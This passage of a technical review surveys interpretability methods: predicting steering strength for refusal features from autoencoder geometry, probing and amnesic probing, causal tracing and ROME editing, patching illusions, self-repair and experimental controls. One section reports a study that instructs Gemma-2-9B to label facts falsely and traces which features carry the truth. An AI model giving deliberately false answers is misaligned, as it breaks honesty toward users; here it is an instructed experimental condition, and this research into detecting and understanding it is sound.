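Geometry may still predict something narrower than the whole change in the logits. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used decoder directions to predict how strongly they would need to amplify a feature to make a model refuse more requests. They multiplied the feature's decoder direction d by a strength α and added the result to the residual stream. They tested eight values of α, from 0.25 to 20, on 100 safety-related prompts. The required strength, α*, was the smallest value that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

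Their two main predictors need only the autoencoder's weights. One is a feature's highest cosine with any other decoder direction. The other is neighbour density, its average cosine with the 50 nearest directions. For features that reached the threshold, the rank correlations between density and required strength were:

| Model and layer | Features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.288 |
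| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 89 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0 |

The negative sign means that features in crowded neighbourhoods needed less steering strength. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one direction also moves the activation along its neighbours. If a neighbour has a cosine of c with the feature, a step of α along the feature is also a step of αc along the neighbour. Suppose a feature and its 50 neighbours all promote refusal equally. The combined push is α(1 + 50 × 0.2) = 11α if the average cosine is 0.2, but 6α if it is 0.1, so the more isolated feature needs nearly twice the strength. If the neighbours did not affect refusal, their density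 would not change the strength needed.

The data support this explanation. In one set of 73 features, the neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. But the refusal direction was the average of the selected features' own directions, so features near the centre of that group would tend to have well-aligned neighbours. Perhaps these central features need less steering strength because they point towards refusal themselves. If so, a feature's cosine with the refusal direction might predict the strength needed as well as density does.

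The predictions are useful for ranking features but not for choosing a strength. When Khan and colleagues separated features that needed a strength of 3 or less from the rest, the AUC ranged from 0.610 to 0.822. But a regression on their measures explained at most 7% of the variation in required strength among held-out features. Still, in the larger dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, density had a correlation of −0.435 with the required strength, stronger than the −0.339 for the change in refusals at a strength of 1, which takes little compute to measure.

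The results for other models are reasons for caution. The Llama correlations are small and come from single runs. In Qwen, 15 of the 113 features never reached the threshold, and including them gave a positive correlation of 0.275. Khan and colleagues conclude that geometry predicts whether a Qwen feature can be steered at all, but the direction is the opposite of Gemma's, since the features that failed tended to be in crowded neighbourhoods. Applying the Gemma rule to Qwen would therefore have favoured the wrong features. The relationship also disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where strong steering often made the text incoherent.

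Even in Gemma, predicting the required strength does not show what the feature does. Khan and colleagues first chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts and discarded those that hardly changed the output in a trial intervention. Density then helped to rank the remaining features for a behaviour they had already picked. A cluster of features about cooking could be as dense as one about refusal, so density alone could not identify which behaviour would change.

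Comparing features with a direction for the behaviour itself avoids that problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that features similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and that choosing only those whose activity is most strongly associated with the behaviour is not the best strategy. But features that produce one behaviour equally well may differ in what else they change. Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work, but their proposed mechanism gives a reason to expect them, since moving the activation along a direction with many close neighbours also moves it along those neighbours, which may have nothing to do with refusal.

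## Causal tracing and probing: where information can be read and where it is used

Researchers usually label a feature after finding it, but in probing they first choose a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and then test whether it can be read from a model's activations. They train a probe on the activations for words with known labels and measure its accuracy on other words.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is a separate program that plays no part in the model's computation. Barez and colleagues describe how probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued much of what activations contain. They add that researchers still need to consider carefully what the presence of information can prove.

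### Removing what a probe can read

One way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier W to predict a property, then projected every activation h onto the vectors for which Wh = 0, so that this classifier could no longer tell the labels apart. They repeated this with new classifiers trained on what remained, until a new one was at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

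They applied this to the last layer of BERT for six grammatical and other properties, and measured how well the model could still predict words. In this test BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
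| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a model can contain information without using it. A probe could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing the boundary information did not hurt word prediction at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

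They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removing a property (p = 0.87). The figures in the table give a rank correlation of −0.09. But this result depends on how one scores the probes. The probe for named entities had the highest accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would have been right 86.1% of the time. If we subtract each probe's own guessing baseline from its accuracy, the rank correlation with damage rises to 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation, so the study is better evidence that readability and use sometimes differ than that they are generally unrelated.

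The damage also partly reflects how much the procedure removed. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on the first three properties. With the original procedure, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases. They then used two methods that remove only about one direction per label. Depending on the method, word accuracy fell to 79% or 87% for syntactic relations, 65% or 71% for fine parts of speech, and 87% or 90% for coarse ones. Removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT therefore uses these properties, but much less than the original results suggested.

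### Removing too little

Many studies remove only the one direction that a probe has found, which can leave the same information readable elsewhere in the activation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose an activation stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. The model fails if later layers use the first copy, and nothing changes if they use the second. The information is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

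Jiang found the same problem in real networks. One task was parity, tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M (which is not a transformer), removing one direction had little or no clear effect. Removing up to 256 directions reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The results varied widely between training runs, and the procedure often ran out of directions before the information was gone. Even so, the results show that a small effect from removing a single direction can be very misleading.

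*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied false premises in the language model Minerva-7B. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77, but ablating the probe's direction changed the model's output in only three cases, no more than a control ablation for an unrelated word. The paper concludes that the probe had found a real representation that did not control the answer. That conclusion is fair for this direction, but the model could still have used other copies of the same information.

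The layer where a probe works best may also be the wrong place to intervene. On a task that required tracking bracket nesting depth, Jiang's probe was most accurate at layer 11 of Pythia-160M, but ablating its direction lowered task accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points. In Mamba, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, but ablation there lowered task accuracy by less than one point, compared with 46 points at layer 19. These ablations removed only one direction, so they show where the model was easiest to disrupt, not necessarily where it used the information.

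### Which parts of a probe matter?

A probe's direction can contain both parts that the model uses and parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when labeling factual statements true or false. They then made two rankings of sparse autoencoder features. One used |w · d|, the absolute dot product between a truth probe w and a feature's decoder direction d. The other used how sensitive the gap between the logits for "True" and "False" was to the feature's strength.

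Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used for the rankings, removing slightly larger sets of shared and probe-only features flipped 12.2% and 8.5% of answers, a narrower gap. In one test of the shared features, nearly all the flips were from "True" to "False", so removing these features did not make the model more honest.

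The shared features could be expected to do better, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the output. A fairer comparison uses only the probe. The 16 features with the highest |w · d| flipped 6.1% of answers, but the top 16 flipped 17.6% when the ranking also took into account how active each feature was on these prompts. As in the tests on vision models, a feature's activity mattered as well as its direction, so the probe was a better guide to what the model used than the dot product alone suggested.

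### Tracing a fact through the model

Causal tracing doesn't use a probe. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it to find which activations carry a fact to the output. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the right answer is "Seattle", the method takes three steps:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model normally and record the activation at every token and layer.
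2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify the subject, and let it finish.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but replace the activation at one token and one layer with its clean version. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The effect of the restored activation is

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

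*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a very similar prompt with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and reports a probability of 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation brought the probability back to 50%, its indirect effect would be 49.9 percentage points. Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a map of where restoration helps.

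Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring activations had the strongest effects in two areas. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, where activations are bound to matter because the model is about to produce its answer. The other was in earlier layers at the last token of the subject. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation at the last subject token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. MLPs contributed much more than attention there, with peak effects of 6.6 and 1.6 points.

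Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME, which changes one matrix W in one MLP. If k is the input that represents the Space Needle and v is an output that makes the model answer "Paris", the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

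Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records how the MLP's inputs vary in ordinary text, and including it limits how much the edit changes other facts. In one test of 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

The same general pattern also appears in newer models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two areas in every language model it tested, using a related patching method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the early MLP site in four models, two of which fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. The exact depth of this site varies, and in Llama-3.1-8B, *Moir* (2026) places it in layers 2 to 8, with a peak at layer 4.

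The location of a single fact is less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that an average map should not be used to assign one fact to one layer.

### Why tracing does not show where to edit

The layer where causal tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing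 effects outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually work, but could still be edited within those layers.

This test is less informative than it looks because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer but the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and a second model. They also tried tasks that should have suited tracing better, such as erasing or strengthening a known fact. Tracing did best on the task most like tracing itself, in which they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the right answer anyway, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

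Tracing and editing are both interventions, and neither measures an angle, so geometry does not explain why their results differ. Tracing tests whether restoring an activation in a corrupted run brings back the old answer, while editing tests whether changing a weight produces a new answer in a normal run. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle" and layer 5 adds nothing, so only layer 15 stands out in a trace. If an edit makes layer 5 add 5 to the score of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", because the residual stream adds up the contributions of both layers and "Paris" now has the higher score. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute. The animal-number study had a comparable mismatch, since patching showed when the model's choice of animal was determined but not what a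 student model would learn.

More recent work gives somewhat more support to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. For speech, however, the two positions compared led to the same layers, so that comparison supports using tracing to choose a word but doesn't test whether it helps choose a layer. Hase and colleagues also accepted that tracing helps identify the last token of the subject. To choose a layer, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients instead, and reports an average improvement of 8.69% over random layers in three models.

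### Rhymes that a model encodes early but does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probing with patching at the same position in much newer models. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and had it write the second. A model that plans ahead might choose a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the second line.

Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break did far better than probes that predicted words equally far ahead in ordinary text. To check whether the information was concentrated at the line break, they compared probe accuracy there with accuracy at the next position. The gap was clearly above zero in every size of Gemma-3, rising from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3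 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

For the patching test, they ran the model on two lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from the second run into the first. A patch succeeded if the new line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often this happened when they patched every layer at one position:

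| Model | Probe gap clearly above zero | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to a patch at the line break. In the other 13, the success rate was between 0% and 7%. Steering produced the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

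In Gemma-3-27B, the last word controlled the rhyme until about layer 30, and the line break controlled it in later layers. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads (units that move information between positions) in layers 28 and 30. Changing only what these heads copied from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best layer.

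In the other models, the line break probably contains the rhyme because attention has copied information about the previous word there. When these models later produce the rhyme, they can attend directly to "fright". A patch at the line break leaves "fright" in place, so the result shows only that the copy at the line break cannot override the original word. The copy may still have some influence. The patching test used only five pairs of lines, so the exact rate for Gemma-3-27B is uncertain, but the small sample cannot explain the large contrast with the other models.

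### When readable steps go with larger effects

Information that can be read from a model's activations is sometimes also information the model uses. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied two-step questions, such as finding the opposite of "bogus" and translating it into Spanish. The model may or may not pass through "authentic" on the way to "auténtico". They used the logit lens to look for the intermediate word in Llama-3.2-3B and scored it by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the word ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, and so on.

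The antonym usually appeared before its translation. When the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually did not appear at all. Across all tasks, 82% of examples had a peak score below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate answer tended to be either easy to read or almost absent.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a readable word affected the output by copying an activation from another run into the Spanish run. The other run used a different word and a different second step, such as translating the opposite of that word into German. They copied the activation at the place where the intermediate answer was easiest to read. If it carried the other word's antonym, the model should then favour the Spanish translation of that antonym. That translation rose by an average of 0.20 on their measure, but the German translation also rose, by 0.24, so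 the activation carried more than the antonym. The original answer fell by 0.95, so much of the effect was the loss of that answer.

The patches generally had larger effects when the intermediate answer was readable. This could just reflect differences between tasks, since antonyms were usually readable and film directors were not. But the difference also appeared among questions about a product's manufacturer, although the effects there were smaller. The arithmetic results were less convincing, because the patch mainly promoted the other run's final answer and may have contained no intermediate number. The experiment gives good evidence that readable antonyms affect the answer, and weaker evidence for the other tasks.

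Static geometry also predicted which tasks would have readable intermediate answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed vector t to a question's input embedding x would give the answer's unembedding row y, so that y ≈ x + t. The better this worked for a task, the less often an intermediate answer appeared. This relationship explained 65% of the variation between tasks in how often intermediate answers appeared in the 3-billion-parameter model, and 66% on average across five models with up to 13 billion parameters. A plausible reason is that the model can compute the answer directly when x and y are related so simply.

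However, the logit lens is a static measure, so this correlation links one kind of geometry to another. The share explained fell to 30% when Khandelwal and Pavlick instead read the intermediate answers with a method that runs the activation through more of the model. The patching results support the link to causal effect for some tasks, but they do not test whether the fit of y ≈ x + t predicts the size of a patch's effect.

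## How interventions can mislead too

Measured effects, which the comparisons so far have used as the standard for judging geometry, can also mislead. An intervention can produce the expected output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Removing a component can have little effect on the output even if that component normally contributes a great deal.

### A patch that opens an unused route

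Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. If h is the recipient's activation, a is the donor's and v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h + (v · a − v · h)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work along a direction the model doesn't use. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The first value varies with the input but has no effect, and the second would have a strong effect but is always 0, so only the third carries information to the output.

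Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the mixed direction takes the difference in the first value and adds half of it to the second, which raises the output by 4. This has the same effect as patching the third value, although the two directions are at right angles. In this case the cosine of 0 is the better guide to how the network normally works.

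Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to the other person, so the answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The donor prompt had the two names in the opposite order, and a successful patch would make the model favour "John". The table gives the average reduction in the gap between the two names' logits, where more than 100% means that the model now tends to prefer the wrong name:

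| Part patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that is read later | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that is not | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of its 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero, so many such mixtures are possible. Removing the part of the trained direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

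The residual-stream direction passed the same tests, where "read later" meant read by the three attention heads that copy the name to the output. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those heads' attention was most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, so geometric similarity and causal effect agreed.

Unused routes may also explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing does not locate it. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with changes along one direction of the MLP's activation. When they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the effect almost disappeared.

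### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that ordinary activations vary partly along directions that later weights map to zero, so a faithful direction can have a component along them. In the toy network, the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so a direction that everyone accepts as faithful appears to fail the test.

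That calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the mixed direction, because this network has only one output, so every direction has the same readable part, up to length. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one only 20%. Neither version of the test can separate the two directions in this example. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

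Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They add that the logit gap can shrink by a large percentage when nothing important has changed, for example by about 50% when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair criticism of the metric, but it doesn't apply to this result, because the average gap was about 3.5 and a 46.7% reduction takes typical odds from 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it might not work for any others.

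Much of the remaining dispute is about what a successful patch is meant to prove. The mixed direction controls the toy network's output, which may be enough for someone who wants to steer it. It is misleading only as an account of how the network normally computes its answer. Later work has begun to test how often patches mislead in this way in real models.

### Activations outside the normal range

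Patching can produce unnatural activations even when the patched-in values come from natural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found that patching with mean differences, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and DAS all moved real activations away from their usual distribution.

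A change that leaves that distribution is harmless to most claims about behaviour if later layers ignore it, but it can undermine a claim about the normal mechanism if it activates a route the model doesn't normally use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. Almost any change, however small, would do the same, because prompts correspond to isolated points in activation space. The proof therefore doesn't show which interventions are misleading.

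In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases where the right answer was known by adding hidden routes to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. Switching the routes off revealed which successful interventions had depended on them.

Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for identifying successes that relied on a planted route. An AUC below 0.5 means that these successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Trained directions were especially likely to rely on planted routes. When the routes pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on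 this task depended on those routes.

Liu and Chen instead look at the layers after the intervention. They restrict each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, with AUCs from 0.82 to 1.00. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUCs for the three larger models fell to 0.39–0.70.

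In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that was barred from using the most important directions. On a verb-agreement task, about 30% of its successes showed this dependence. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring, but the test caught at most 2.6% of planted routes that used only unusual combinations. Liu and Chen also intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer problems than inside MLPs. It is therefore still unclear how often the original MLP effect occurs.

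### When other components compensate

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer could cause another to compensate, which is now called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing an attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the fall in that logit after ablation. If the head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The direct contribution is essentially the dot product of the head's output with the token's unembedding row, so self-repair is the difference between a static measure and a causal effect.

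The gap can be very large. For the sentences about Mary and John, three heads in GPT-2 Small help copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changed the logit difference between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

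Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by measuring how much more removing a head matters once the main heads are gone. This method identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they instead began by removing other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much. The AUC fell to 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

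Some self-repair after an ablation happens without backup components. Removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. The amount of self-repair also varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the contribution removed.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what looks like repair after an ablation is usually an opposing effect that was already active before it. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.8. Removing the first neuron also removes that response, so the score falls by only 0.2, even though the second neuron has not taken over the first one's job. The dot product correctly gives the first neuron's direct contribution as 1, and the ablation correctly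 gives its net contribution as 0.2.

One study varied the one or two neurons that mattered most when each of four models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Within the normal range, their contributions changed roughly linearly, with no sign of a backup switching on at some threshold. The study covers mainly one task, so it doesn't rule out genuine backups elsewhere.

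The cosine between a key neuron's output vector and a later component's input weights predicted fairly well how strongly the two were coupled, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. It did not predict whether the later component would oppose or reinforce the neuron.

Compensation is one example of how the effect of changing one component depends on the state of the others. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that activation patching includes these interactions in the effect it assigns to a single component. The interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and are negligible if the model is nearly linear between them.

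### Corruption, metric and strength

Patching results also depend on how researchers create the corrupted run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared random noise, which causal tracing uses, with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, but swapping did not. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, depending on the number of layers patched together.

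Adding noise may partly break the mechanism being studied. In the sentences about Mary and John, the attention heads that copy the name normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the name was replaced, they attended just as strongly to the new answer, but with noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement where a suitable substitute exists. They do not claim that the results from noise are false. In some arithmetic tests, replacement gave the sharper peak.

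Patching several layers together can exaggerate a peak too. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. The layers may well work together, but such a peak is not evidence about any single layer.

The choice of metric can hide components that work against the right answer. In one test, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head known to oppose the right answer lowered it by 0.022, too little to reach the detection threshold. The difference between the two names' logits has no such lower limit, and using it as the metric did reveal the head. But that metric would not detect a patch that made some third name the most likely answer, while KL divergence would.

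Strength matters even in an ablation that seems to have none. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones. Setting it to 4 removes the difference, whereas setting it to 0 goes well past the normal value for "false". Ahmad and colleagues calculate the strength of any such replacement v as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the value for the opposite statement minus the original value. A λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the distinction, and −1 gives it the opposite statement's value. For a true statement in this example, zeroing the neuron gives a λ of −2, twice as far from the midpoint as an ordinary false statement. In the real models, the straight-line relationship held only between −1 and 1, and the response levelled off beyond −1.

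Large steering vectors raise the same problem, and the path activations are steered along matters as well as the distance. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), as in the earlier work on curved steering paths, steering in a straight line moved a model's predictions further from the intended ones than following the model's natural activations did.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

If steering raises the desired answer's logit by 2 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on 30, the average is a gain of 1.1, which obscures the 30 prompts where steering backfired. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a case like this with steering on questions about gun rights. The average rose smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of the examples moved the wrong way. In another case, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the task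 with two names, but it was involved in only one of the two possible name orders.

Averaging an intervention's effect over answer formats can also hide a format in which the intervention fails. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length in four formats. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answers and 5.49 and 4.71 in two other formats, but 0 when the answers were reversed. This may be because the vectors promoted both an answer's meaning and its label, and reversing the answers made these two effects oppose each other.

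### Controls

Each of these faults calls for a different check:

| Possible fault | Control | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance would have worked | Many random directions with matched length and side effects | They change the behaviour about as much |
| The intervention is too strong | A range of strengths, including those that occur naturally | The effect appears only at unnatural strengths |
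| The patch opens an unused route | A whole activation from a natural donor prompt | The effect disappears |
| Other components compensate | Removing the likely backups as well | The damage is more than the separate effects add up to |
| The effect depends on wording or format | New prompts, facts and answer formats | The effect disappears or reverses |
| The average hides variation | Results for each example | Many examples move the wrong way |

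A random direction of the same length as the steering vector is often not an adequate control, because most random directions disturb the output less than concept directions do. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also used random directions matched on the KL divergence that steering caused on unrelated prompts. Its third control was a vector built from shuffled labels. The real steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the direction mattered, but not that the model itself uses it.

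A single random direction is also a weak control, because it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one such direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The trained direction still had a much larger effect, moving the behaviour 18 to 34 points relative to the random one.

### Which disagreements might be artefacts?

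These faults could explain some of the earlier disagreements between geometry and effect. The 800 orthogonal vectors that made a model write code had to be much longer than the original vector, so they may have worked by producing unusual activations. If so, they reveal little about how the model normally represents code. Removing the false-premise direction in Minerva-7B may have had no effect because later components compensated. The difference between where tracing locates a fact and where an edit succeeds could be partly due to the noise used in tracing and to edits acting through routes the model doesn't normally use.

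Compensation is a less likely explanation for the phrase boundaries that BERT encoded but did not need, because the experimenters removed them at the last layer. Unnatural activations cannot explain the weak correlation between output-vector cosines and the effect of numbers on animals, because that experiment changed only a number in the prompt and the model produced every activation itself.
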